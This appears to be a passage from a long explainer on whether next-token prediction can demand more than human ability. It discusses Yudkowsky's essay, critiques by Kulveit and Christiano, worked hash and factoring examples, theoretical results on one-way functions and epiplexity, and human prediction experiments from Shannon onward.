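Yudkowsky's modest conclusion is that predicting text as well as possible takes more than human ability. The medical example is enough to show this, as long as some records contain signs that their authors can't interpret.

The essay also makes stronger claims, including that "in general" it takes more intelligence to predict a particular thing than to generate a realistic one. This is often true, but there are exceptions. If a language model writes a text by sampling tokens from its own probabilities, an exact copy of the model predicts that text as well as anything can. Prediction becomes harder than generation when the generator used something the predictor can't see, such as a test result, a private plan or a discarded draft.

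Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". This sentence drew the most criticism, including from the AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano, partly because being human isn't a task with a score. One reviewer of the essay accused it of a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under attack. The reviewer took the bold claim to be that the training task is harder than the human task, and the safer one to be that being human isn't enough to solve the training task. More intelligent people also do better at living a human life, so greater than human intelligence would help with that task too.

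Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had meant the safer claim that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task." He said he was answering the ceiling argument, and he agreed that the training task is not harder than the tasks humans evolved to solve if both are done perfectly.

He also endorsed another commenter's reading, in which "harder" means harder than doing something only as well as people actually do it. The commenter added that practically every task is harder in this sense, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. On this reading the claim is correct but much less striking. Calculating pi isn't limited to human ability either, and a short program can do it far better than any person without being able to do anything else.

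The last of the stronger claims is that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as people do, since their task is different from being human, and harder. The same reviewer objected that only the difference should matter, not the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued more fully that people predict each other partly by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are built alike. A network starts with nothing like a human brain and has to predict millions of different people, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find other methods.

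That is plausible, but the similarity between human brains could also favour the opposite result. If all writers think in roughly the same way, a network might predict them more efficiently by learning one general model of human thought and adjusting it for each writer. Yudkowsky guesses that working out exactly who is speaking would take more intelligence than simulating them afterwards. He compares this to making stone tools, where someone predicting how a flint will chip isn't mostly behaving like a flint. But a flint doesn't think, so the analogy doesn't show whether the most efficient way to predict a thinker is to think in a similar way.

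The tasks may also be less different than the essay suggests. Astral Codex Ten argues that human brains, too, learn largely by predicting what comes next, but from sights and sounds instead of tokens. If that is right, brains and language models have similar training tasks but very different data and machinery. Finding out how similarly they think would take experiments on actual networks.

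## The hash and prime-factor examples worked through

The hash and prime-factor examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* resemble very little human writing, but they are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much harder the text is to predict than to write.

### Functions that are hard to reverse

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called the text's hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so the hashes look unrelated even though the texts differ only in a capital letter. An ordinary computer can compute the hash of a short text in about a millionth of a second. Nobody knows a much better way to recover a text from its hash than to hash one guess after another until one matches.

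Theorists study an idealised version of this, the one-way function. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, call a function $f$ one-way if an efficient program can compute it, but every efficient program $A$ that tries to reverse it almost always fails:

$$\Pr_{x}\left[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

Here $x$ is a random input of $n$ bits. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For every constant $c > 0$, $\epsilon(n)$ eventually drops below $1/n^c$. The program succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, even if that input isn't $x$. The definition concerns typical inputs, so a function that is hard to reverse only in rare cases doesn't qualify.

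Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle a decades-old open question by showing that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist because modern cryptography depends on them and many people have tried and failed to break the best candidates.

Multiplying two large primes is another candidate, because the multiplication is easy but no published method for ordinary computers efficiently recovers the primes from the product.

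### Lists that are easy to write

A web page might have a thousand lines, each containing a hash followed by the text that produced it. The page's author doesn't need to know anything about code-breaking. They think of a text, run a hash program on it, and put the result at the start of the line. A language model processes the line from left to right, so it has to predict the text from the hash alone.

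The prime-factor list works the same way. The writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". To predict what follows "8051", a predictor has to find 83, for instance by trying to divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes. This is nearly all the difficulty, because dividing 8051 by 83 then gives 97.

With primes of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits, trial division would take far too long. A predictor that can't factor the product loses about 1,000 bits on the first prime, while one with unlimited computation loses nothing if the smaller prime always comes first. In 1996 Don Coppersmith published an efficient way to factor such a product given the leading half of one prime's digits. A predictor that used his method would lose only about 500 bits, because it could compute the rest of the prime after seeing the first half.

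Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't predict the factors of large numbers, but a predictor could factor smaller products that people can't factor quickly. An ordinary computer can factor the product of two ten-digit primes in a fraction of a second, while a person using trial division might have to try hundreds of millions of primes. A predictor that found the factors would have a loss roughly 27 bits lower per line than one that guessed among the possible primes.

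### A 40-bit text and its hash

Now suppose a writer draws eight characters at random from an alphabet of 32. Each character carries 5 bits, so the text has an entropy of 40 bits and there are $2^{40}$ possible texts. The writer also computes the text's 256-bit hash.

If the text comes first, every predictor loses at least 40 bits on it on average, since all the texts are equally likely. A predictor that can compute SHA-256 then predicts the whole hash with no further loss, while one that can't loses another 256 bits because it can't distinguish the hash from random characters.

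If the hash comes first, a predictor with unlimited computation can hash all $2^{40}$ texts and so learn which hashes are possible. Each of roughly the first 40 bits of the hash costs it 1 bit and halves the number of texts that still fit. After that only one or two texts usually remain, and the rest of the line costs almost nothing. The total is again 40 bits. (Two texts could in theory share the same hash, but the chance is far too small to matter.)

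A predictor that can compute hashes but not reverse them loses 256 bits on the hash, since it can't identify which hashes are possible. It then loses 40 bits on the text, for a total of about 296 bits.

| Order on the page | Predictor | Loss on the text | Loss on the hash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then hash | Can compute the hash | 40 bits | 0 | 40 bits |
| Text, then hash | Can't compute the hash | 40 bits | 256 bits | 296 bits |
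| Hash, then text | Unlimited computation | 0 | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Hash, then text | Can compute but not reverse the hash | 40 bits | 256 bits | 296 bits |

The predictor in the last row may know everything about how the writer works, including that the writer draws eight random characters and runs SHA-256, and it could produce such lines just as well itself. Its loss is still 256 bits higher than necessary on every line. This contradicts the second step of the ceiling argument, that a good enough model of the writers would predict their text as well as any predictor could.

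No person or program that contributed to this page can reverse the hash, so raising the ceiling to the best of them, as one could with the chess example, doesn't help either.

### Why the order matters

The chain rule of probability allows us to split the probability of a hash $h$ and a text $x$ in either order:

$$P(h, x) = P(x)\,P(h \mid x) = P(h)\,P(x \mid h)$$

A predictor's total loss is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities it assigns. If it assigns the true probabilities, that product is the same in both orders, so the unlimited predictor loses 40 bits either way.

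The chain rule doesn't show how much work it takes to find each factor, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, point out. In this example, $P(x)$ is $2^{-40}$ for every text, and $P(h \mid x)$ is 1 for the correct hash and 0 for every other, so both are easy to compute. To get from these to the probability of the text given the hash, we need Bayes' rule:

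$$P(x \mid h) = \frac{P(x)\,P(h \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(h \mid x')}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over all $2^{40}$ texts, and nobody knows a shortcut for it. A limited predictor's probabilities still multiply by the chain rule to give a probability for every complete line, but these are not the true probabilities of the lines.

A model can therefore handle one order perfectly and still be unable to answer the reverse question. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes more generally that exact conditioning on complete sequences can be hard even for models whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute. A model trained only on lines with the text first could learn to predict them as well as possible, but filling in a missing text before a given hash would still require a search.

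Because each hash comes before its text, predicting the page also differs from ordinary compression. One can store the page by keeping only the texts, at 40 bits each, and recomputing the hashes when needed. This takes far less space than a code based on any predictor that can't reverse the hash. Mazor and colleagues prove that efficient next-token prediction is equivalent, to within 2 bits per document, to a more restricted kind of compression, in which the compressed versions sort into the same alphabetical order as the originals. Keeping only the texts doesn't preserve that order, because sorting the lines by hash scrambles the order of the texts.

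### What a search would cost

Trying every 40-bit text means computing about 1.1 trillion hashes. A person with a computer could do this in about 18 minutes at a billion hashes a second, but a language model would have to do it while predicting a token. SHA-256 mixes its input in 64 successive rounds of several operations each, so computing even one hash would be difficult within the roughly 200 sequential steps that Yudkowsky assumes for GPT-4.

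A partial search helps a predictor much more with the text than with the hash. Suppose the predictor can test about a million candidates before each character. Once it has the hash and the first four characters of the text, about a million endings remain, so it can find the other four characters by testing them against the hash. This reduces its total loss from 296 to 276 bits. The same search saves only about 0.0002 bits on the hash on average, because the million texts it tries include the writer's only about one time in a million. To predict the hash much better, the predictor would have to try a large share of the trillion possible texts.

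A predictor could also do the search once and store the result. A list of all the texts, sorted by their hashes, takes up about 5.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. With this list, the predictor could quickly find the texts that match the part of the hash seen so far and calculate the exact probability of the next bit. So a practical system can solve the 40-bit problem if it has either the list or the time to search.

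Neither approach is practical for 80-bit texts. Searching them at a billion hashes a second would take 38 million years, and the list would fill trillions of hard disks. Theorists ask how the required time and storage grow as texts get longer, because a large enough table can solve any problem of fixed size.

### How a generator avoids the problem

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* contrasts the hash example with adversarial training. There, the generative network can use 40 bits of its random noise as the text, compute the hash, and output the hash followed by the text. A discriminator that checks the hash will find nothing wrong. (If the discriminator can't compute hashes, the generative network can get away with 256 random bits instead.)

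The generative network can do this without reversing the hash because it chooses the text before it outputs the hash. A next-token predictor has to predict the text from a hash that someone else chose.

A language model that writes such a page one token at a time has a similar problem, even though nobody is scoring its predictions. If it writes a random-looking hash first, it must then find a text that fits. Arnon and colleagues prove that this is hard for any one-way function, in a setting where the program sees only what it has already written. Their argument is short:

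1. Suppose an efficient program writes outputs followed by matching inputs, left to right, and the divergence between the true distribution and the program's is at most $\log_2 n$ bits.
2. Give it an output $y$ computed from a random input, as if the program had written $y$ itself, and let it continue.
3. For the divergence to be that small, the continuation must be a correct input for $y$ with probability at least $1/n$.
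4. The program therefore reverses the function far more often than the definition of a one-way function allows.

The difficulty disappears if the program can write in a different order. Arnon and colleagues describe a program that can insert tokens anywhere, so it writes the input first and then inserts the output in front of it. A program with private memory can also avoid the difficulty by choosing the text and storing it before writing the hash. Arnon and colleagues also show how to replace $k$ bits of private memory with extra computation, which grows roughly as $2^k$. Replacing the memory of a 40-bit text increases the computation by a factor of about a trillion, the same as the number of candidates in the search.

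A chatbot that reasons before it answers could choose a text in its private notes, hash it there, and then print both. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. Hidden text *before* the visible text lets a model generate distributions that it otherwise couldn't, while hidden text after it adds nothing. The hashing method works only when the model chooses the text itself. When it has to predict a page that someone else wrote, it can still use notes to search for longer.

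### Results on next-token probabilities

Lin and colleagues also prove that next-token probabilities can be hard to compute even when complete strings are easy to check. Their example uses logical formulas such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)". Each string is a formula followed by true or false values for its variables that make the formula true. Such a string is easy to check by substituting the values. But a model has to know whether any solution starts with "true" to predict the first value after the formula. Lin and colleagues show how to rewrite any formula so that answering this question also determines whether the original formula has a solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to decide that for every formula.

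The theorem rests on a standard assumption, NP ⊄ P/poly. Roughly, this means that no efficient program can solve every problem in NP, even with precomputed hints for each input length, as long as the hints aren't too long. A model's weights are hints of this kind. The theorem therefore applies no matter how much data or computation went into training, unless the model's size grows faster than any fixed power of the length of the text. Under the same assumption, even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard.

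This first result is about strings that are easy to *check*, which aren't necessarily easy to write. The paper's results on hidden text are closer to the hash example. A writer can choose the true and false values first, write a formula that they satisfy, and then delete the values. Only formulas with a solution can appear in text produced this way. If a model could efficiently compute the next-token probabilities, multiplying them together would give the probability of a formula, which would be above zero only if the formula had a solution.

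*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that filtering can have the same effect. If P ≠ NP, there is an efficient language model and an easy yes-or-no check such that no efficient language model can produce exactly the outputs that pass the check. People also filter their writing when they publish the one attempt at a proof that worked and throw away the others.

These results show only that some cases are hard, and those cases might be rare. Mazor and colleagues show that the average loss can also be high. Like Finzi and colleagues, they use a pseudorandom generator, which exists if one-way functions do. Each document consists of the generator's output, a string of $2n$ bits, followed by the random $n$-bit seed that produced it. The entropy is only $n$ bits, but for long seeds the average loss of every efficient next-token model exceeds this by nearly $n$ bits or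 more.

The proof turns a good predictor into a test for randomness. The probabilities that a model gives to all strings of $2n$ bits add up to 1, so a truly random string gets $2^{-2n}$ on average. If the model had a much lower loss on the generator's strings, it would give many of them a noticeably higher probability than that. We could then use these probabilities to tell the generator's strings from random ones, which no efficient program can do if the generator is secure.

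The figure of 296 bits in the hash example depends on more than this theorem. It assumes that SHA-256's output looks random to the predictor, and that no part of the text can be recovered more easily than by trial and error. A one-way function needn't have either property. For example, its outputs could all begin with a hundred zeros, which would be easy to predict. Cryptographers have good reasons to expect SHA-256 to have both properties, but nobody has proved that it does.

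Mazor and colleagues also consider the case where no one-way functions exist, even in a slightly weaker sense. Any text that an efficient program can write then has an efficient next-token predictor that is correct up to a small error. They base this on a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. So whether predicting such text can be fundamentally harder than writing it depends on whether one-way functions exist.

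### What the examples prove

The hash example proves that predicting text as well as possible can take more ability than writing it. A predictor that tried every text would reach the lowest possible loss, 40 bits per line, and no person could come close to that by reading the page. Only the stronger claim, that no efficient model could reach that loss either, depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist.

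That stronger claim also makes the example less useful for forecasting. If nothing can reverse a long hash in a reasonable time, a model far more intelligent than any person would have about the same loss on it as a model of human ability. The task leaves room for better-than-human prediction, but no model could reach it in practice. Factoring medium-sized numbers is a better example because a more capable predictor could do it and lower its loss.

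Ordinary documents also contain milder versions of the same problem. A mathematics teacher can write an integration exercise by choosing the answer and differentiating it, which is usually much easier than integrating. A student, or a model predicting the answer key, has to integrate. Getting better at integration would lower the model's loss, although many people can already solve such exercises.

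The examples don't show how often real text contains cases like the exercise or the long hash. Most hashes on the internet are different from both. A software download page, for example, often lists the hash of a large file without including the file, so a model could predict the hash only if the file or the same hash had appeared elsewhere in its training data or prompt.

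## The objection that a hard task does not show what a limited learner learns

Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano criticised Yudkowsky's essay, but they agree with him that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human ability. They doubt that we can infer much from this about the models people train. A real model has limited size and data, and what it learns depends on those limits as well as on the task.

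### Brains as predictors

In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit objected mainly to the claim that the training task is harder than being a human. He wrote that human brains are predictors too, because they work partly to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will register next. His example is a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on detecting the Higgs boson. The friend's brain needed a model of what huge numbers of particle collisions would look like after complicated detectors and computers had processed them. To predict the senses perfectly, a brain would have to understand more or less everything that can be understood. Kulveit argues that, with unlimited resources, the brain's task and the language model's are about equally hard.

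In the neuroscientific theory called predictive coding, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the brain keeps predicting its next sense data and adjusts the connections between neurons in ways that would have predicted it better. A child learns to add partly because addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The essay admits that this is oversimplified and that the match with next-token prediction is close but not exact.

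If the theory is roughly right, a person spends a lifetime on a prediction task with no upper limit on performance and ends up with human ability, so the difficulty of the task can't determine how able the learner becomes. Kulveit attributes the differences between people and GPT models to the data they predict, their architecture and their limits.

When Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to do GPT's task, Kulveit said the comparison looked like a type error, because comparing two tasks requires saying how well each must be done. Predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in your eyes well enough to get by as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but he found that comparison uninformative. At more realistic levels of performance, neither task is clearly harder. A person would fail to predict text as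 well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at a person's task. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that no person can remember, but that is little evidence about which is more intelligent.

Kulveit calls GPT-4 superhuman in width because it models the writing of all humanity. But he thinks humanity could probably beat it at prediction if each person studied one other person closely and read everything that person had written.

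He also doubts that a limited predictor would learn to handle some of Yudkowsky's examples. It has to use its resources where they reduce error most, and a mind that could foresee "mongo" would need so much data and computation that he places it among "weird and incomprehensible Gods". He divides human errors into random ones, which are as unpredictable as lottery numbers, and systematic ones. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to imitate the process that caused them. Limits can therefore make a model think more like people or less like them.

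### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano's example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move before you choose, but encrypted with RSA, a common cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. To play perfectly you would have to break the cipher, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. Yet if you train a player and it wins a third of its games, it has done no better than someone who ignores the message and picks at random. The difficulty of perfect play tells you nothing about this player. (The cipher has to mix random padding into each message. Otherwise, anyone could encrypt the three possible moves with the public key and see which one matches.)

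A predictor that ignores the message has a log loss of 1.58 bits on the opponent's move, and one that can decrypt it has a log loss of zero. If the cipher is secure, no efficient predictor does noticeably better than 1.58 bits.

Christiano agreed that training on this loss could produce wildly superhuman systems, and he expected models to become much smarter than people in the limit. But he thought AI would transform the world well before that limit, so he cared more about what models learn on the way, including how far they copy human reasoning, which is a separate question.

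One defender of the essay replied that Yudkowsky was writing for people who had thought about the subject much less than Christiano. The defender had met skilled Google engineers who believed that models must stop at the human level because the internet is human-level. They dropped this belief when they heard the hash example. This reply is a good defence of the essay as an answer to the ceiling argument, but it doesn't address Christiano's point that we can infer little about a learner from the difficulty of its task.

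### The direction in which training pushes

A better reply appears in a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A commenter argued that Kulveit had misread the essay as a comparison between two tasks, when it was only about the slope of the loss for a model of roughly human ability. On this reading, it matters only whether such a model would lower its loss by becoming more capable, not how hard perfect prediction is or whether any model could get near it. Kulveit answered that he had never denied this and was disputing only one step of the argument, which he still thought was invalid.

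So the two sides disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. But the commenter's reading changes which of Yudkowsky's examples matter. Gradient descent responds only to the slope of the loss at the network's current weights, so training pushes a model towards a new skill only if a slightly better version of what the model already does lowers the loss. The hash example is the clearest proof that the task can demand more than human ability, but it almost completely fails to meet this condition.

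Pressure toward greater ability may also produce no improvement. Kulveit asked his readers to prove that P ≠ NP in the next five minutes for a prize of a million dollars, and then asked whether the hard task and high reward had made them any smarter. One reader answered that they hadn't, but that he had predicted his own sensory input pretty well during those five minutes, since he was sitting in a quiet room, and even better with his eyes closed. He meant that the analogy between brains and language models fails on the limited tasks that either of them actually faces. A person can also make prediction easier by avoiding surprises, as in his joke, while a network in training has to predict whatever document comes next.

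The same reader had pointed out that nobody performs brain surgery on people when they predict something wrongly, whereas training modifies a GPT model after its errors. Kulveit replied that brains modify themselves after errors too, and that the difference that scared him was that human brains don't multiply in size every few months. This concession matters because if limits decide what a learner becomes, developers who keep relaxing those limits should expect more capable models.

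Another commenter thought near-perfect prediction too implausible to deserve more than half a sentence. Someone replied that whether an ability could exist in a network's weights is a separate question from whether training is likely to find it, and that a system could be dangerous without being able to reverse a hash.

### How much a rare skill can save

Suppose that one token in ten million is the first token of a text whose hash has just appeared. As with "mongo", spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary costs 15.6 bits, so perfect reversal saves at most that much on the token. Averaged over all the training text, this is

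$$\frac{15.6}{10^7} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6} \text{ bits per token.}$$

The other tokens of the text and the hash itself also add to the saving. With the 40-bit text from the previous section, unlimited computation saved 256 bits on the whole line, which would be about 26 millionths of a bit per token.

For scale, Finzi and colleagues use a published formula that estimates a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.77 bits per token. Adding 2.6 million weights, or 0.004%, would lower this by the same 1.6 millionths of a bit. The formula also contains a constant of 2.44 bits that remains however large the model or its training data. This constant may include more than the entropy of text, because if none of the models used to fit the formula could reverse a hash, their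 losses on hashed text would be part of it too.

Under this budget, reversing hashes seems hardly worth learning, but useful skills can seem just as unrewarding. In the earlier ammonia test example, knowing a drug's effect saved 0.24 bits per report. If one token in 100,000 were a result of this kind, the average saving would be 2.4 millionths of a bit per token, hardly more than for the hashes. But the same medical fact also helps to predict textbooks, discharge letters and questions on patient forums.

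Examples are also plentiful. If hashed texts appeared once per ten million tokens, a training set of ten trillion tokens would contain a million of them.

### Credit for partial progress

A model can get better at medicine gradually. It might first learn that coughs and fevers go together, then that some drugs make a test result more likely, and then how the dose matters, and each step lowers the loss. Physics can work the same way, since every improvement in predicting Brahe's recorded positions of Mars lowers the loss, up to the limit set by his measurement errors.

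A model learning to reverse a hash gets almost no benefit from a partly correct method. If its method for reversing SHA-256 gets one of the 64 rounds wrong, the output is normally useless, so the model's loss is no lower than if it had no method.

Two commenters under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about whether a model predicting a hash would benefit from better guesses about the hashed text if those guesses were still almost always wrong. A model could guess the text in advance, compute the hash of its guess, and predict that hash. One commenter said that raising the chance of a correct guess from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$ would still help in principle. The other replied that training would strongly select against such a model, because assigning each hash character its base rate of 1 in 64 works far better than predicting the hash of a guess that is nearly always wrong.

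Both have a point. Log loss does reward a model that moves a tiny amount of probability towards its guess. But with a 256-bit hash and a guess that is right once in ten billion times, the best possible use of the guess saves about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ bits per line. At one such line per ten million tokens, the saving is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ bits per token, which would be too small to distinguish from the random variation between batches of training text.

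Easy problems can also lack partial credit. Suppose each document lists 100 random bits and then a final bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the same secret positions are 1 (a parity function). A model that knows all but one of the secret positions still has only a 50% chance of getting the final bit right, so its loss on that bit is 1 bit. That loss drops to zero when the model finds the last position. Yet a person with a computer can easily find the positions, because slightly more than 100 documents give enough simultaneous equations to solve for them.

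Finzi and colleagues cite two results on this problem. Steinhardt and co-authors identified parity in 2016 as a likely case where limited memory greatly increases the data a learner needs. Raz proved in 2018 that a learner needs exponentially many random examples if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits. A large network has more than enough memory for short lists, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning parity on them. But the lack of partial credit is a problem for gradient descent whatever the network's size.

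The patterns that are easy for a predictor to learn therefore needn't be the ones that are easy for people. A predictor could miss patterns that any programmer would find in an afternoon and still learn medical regularities that no doctor has noticed.

### A measure of what a limited learner can learn

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of information that takes the learner's limits into account. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Fix a time limit $T$ and consider every program $P$ that can, within that limit, both draw samples and calculate the probability of any given data. For a dataset $X$, choose the program that minimises

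$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected loss on the whole dataset. Call the winner $P^*$. The epiplexity is its length, and the time-bounded entropy described earlier is its loss:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

Random bits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every string the same probability. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the same two values for any efficient observer. A string such as 010101 repeated many times is low on both. Data with high epiplexity must have many regularities that take a long program to describe.

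The definition expresses Kulveit's point about economy as a calculation. A skill belongs in the best program if it saves more bits over the dataset than it adds to the program's length. If describing the drug's effect takes 100 bits, including it saves bits overall after a little over 400 reports. Hash reversal would also save more bits than it adds. Over ten trillion tokens, a saving of 1.6 millionths of a bit per token adds up to about 2 megabytes, far more than the length of a program that tries every possible text, so only the time limit excludes such a program.

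However, $P^*$ is the best program that exists within the limit, and gradient descent might not find it. A program for the parity function is short and fast, so it could easily be part of $P^*$ even if no network ever learned it. The researchers mention in a footnote that one could count only the models that a given training procedure can reach, but their main definition doesn't have this restriction.

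Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. The rough method measures the area between the loss curve and its final level. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so in both cases the area is small. A long, slow decline gives a large area. A more rigorous method, usually two to ten times slower, trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and adds up the divergences between them. The rough estimates tend to be several times larger, but both methods rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

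### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to explain three results that hold for an observer with unlimited computation and seem wrong in practice.

Classical information theory holds that a deterministic process can't create information. AlphaZero learned chess from rules that fit into a few hundred bytes and ended up with tens of millions of weights and superhuman play. By the classical measure, it gained almost no information, because the rules and the training program already determined the result. But for anyone without the time to run that program, the trained network contains a great deal of information that the rules don't provide.

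The chain rule implies that the information in a dataset doesn't depend on its order. Yet real language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse.

According to the ceiling argument from log loss, training can only match the process that produced the data. The researchers reply that a limited learner may need procedures that this process never used, and in most of their experiments they try to show that a learner acquires such procedures.

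### What the networks learned, and what they didn't

In one set of experiments, transformers had to predict the final row from a starting row of 64 cells after 48 steps of rule 30 and two similar rules. The three rules are equally short, since each lists a cell's next value in eight cases.

| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
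| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps only shift the row by 48 places. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, which a network can learn to recognise. Networks failed to predict 48 steps of Rule 30, although they could predict eight in the earlier experiment. After eight steps each cell depends on 17 of the starting cells, but after 48 it can depend on all 64, and doing only part of the calculation doesn't seem to improve a network's predictions.

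The clearest evidence on the order of learning comes from Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the present one. Each document gave a table of these probabilities for eight symbols, with some rows missing, followed by 512 symbols that a program generated from the complete table. The program only had to look up probabilities, but to predict well the network also had to estimate the missing rows from the symbols so far. It first learned to use the given rows, along with a cruder method based on how common each symbol was. Later it learned to estimate the missing rows, and its loss reached the theoretical minimum. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all rows were missing, because the network then had to learn both to use given rows and to estimate missing ones.

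The program that generated these sequences contained no method for estimating probabilities, so the network can't have copied one from it. The network learned the method because accurate prediction required it, and the cruder method improved its predictions somewhat along the way.

Partial credit may also explain why networks could infer the hidden starting cells of rule 30 in the experiment described earlier. The researchers hid at most five of the 32 cells and ran only four steps, so at most 13 of the final cells depended on the hidden ones. A network could predict the rest without any search, and the hidden cells had at most 32 possible combinations. A long hash has no part that a network can predict without search, and it has many more possible inputs.

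Finzi and colleagues used chess to test whether a harder prediction task teaches a network more. They trained some networks on records of human games with the moves first and the final board last, and others with the board first. Working out the moves from the final board is much harder than the reverse. With little computing power, the order made no difference, probably because both kinds of network had learned only surface statistics. With more, the board-first networks had higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, they did no better than the others on difficult chess puzzles, but they were significantly better at judging how far one side was ahead, despite their higher loss in the original training.

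### Whether limits favour the predictor view

These results give the predictor view some support. A learner that can't calculate exactly what the generating process will do may have to find regularities that the process itself never uses, so limited computing power doesn't necessarily restrict a model to copying the surface of its data. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a detective novel as an everyday illustration.

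The researchers think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved it. They do prove, assuming one-way functions exist, that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this a very modest amount of structure, well below the growth they estimate for natural data.

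More learned structure doesn't always mean greater ability, either. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row on the way. At lower computing budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns and what happens when those collide. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with much lower epiplexity. The researchers think these networks had found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. If so, the patterns the direct networks learned were a substitute for computation they couldn't carry out. The researchers consider this case unusual and expect more computation to uncover more structure in natural data.

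Learning more structure than a tiny program contains is also much easier than learning more than a person knows. The generator in most of these experiments is a few lines of code, while the people who write training text have themselves learned a great deal of structure. Epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, but not whether any of it goes beyond what people know, or whether it is useful. The researchers warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

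So limited computation is a reason to expect models to learn things that weren't in the process that produced their data, but not yet a reason to expect better medicine or physics than the people who wrote the text could manage. By the researchers' estimates, web text has more epiplexity (learnable structure) than chess games or small images, but this is still only a tiny fraction of the text's total information. Nearly all the rest is loss that remains after training, and we can't tell from the estimates how much of it a more capable predictor could remove.

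## Tests of people against models at guessing the next word

To compare models with people at predicting text, we need to know how well people do it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave them the right answer after each guess. The person got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%, counting spaces as letters. In a later version, people kept guessing until they found each letter. When they could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

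Shannon used people to estimate the entropy of English because they were the best predictors he had. He pointed out that if someone guessed a passage letter by letter, an exact twin of that person could reconstruct it from the number of guesses each letter took, so these numbers contain the same information as the text. He used the frequency of each number to estimate the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

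The guessing game doesn't show how confident people are in each guess. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next symbol instead, at odds of 27 for 1. A player who puts a share $q_i$ of their money on the symbol that comes up multiplies the money by $27q_i$. If a player starts with 1 and has $S_n$ after $n$ symbols, then

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\log_{27} S_n\right)\log_2 27 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_i$$

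The left side is Cover and King's estimate and the right side is the player's average log loss, so the bets score people in the same way as language models. (The money is imaginary. At 1.3 bits per symbol, 75 symbols would multiply it by about $10^{78}$.)

Twelve people bet on 75 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, taking about five hours each on average. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, reports individual results of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, and about 1.25 when their bets were combined.

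Computers did worse than people at the time. One program that Kontoyiannis cites had learned from more than 500 million words and needed 1.75 bits per character, and Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, reached about 1.46. Kontoyiannis thought people did better because they follow connections across long stretches of text and understand what it means. He also quotes Thomas Cover's view that a computer able to compress text as well as the best human should count as understanding it.

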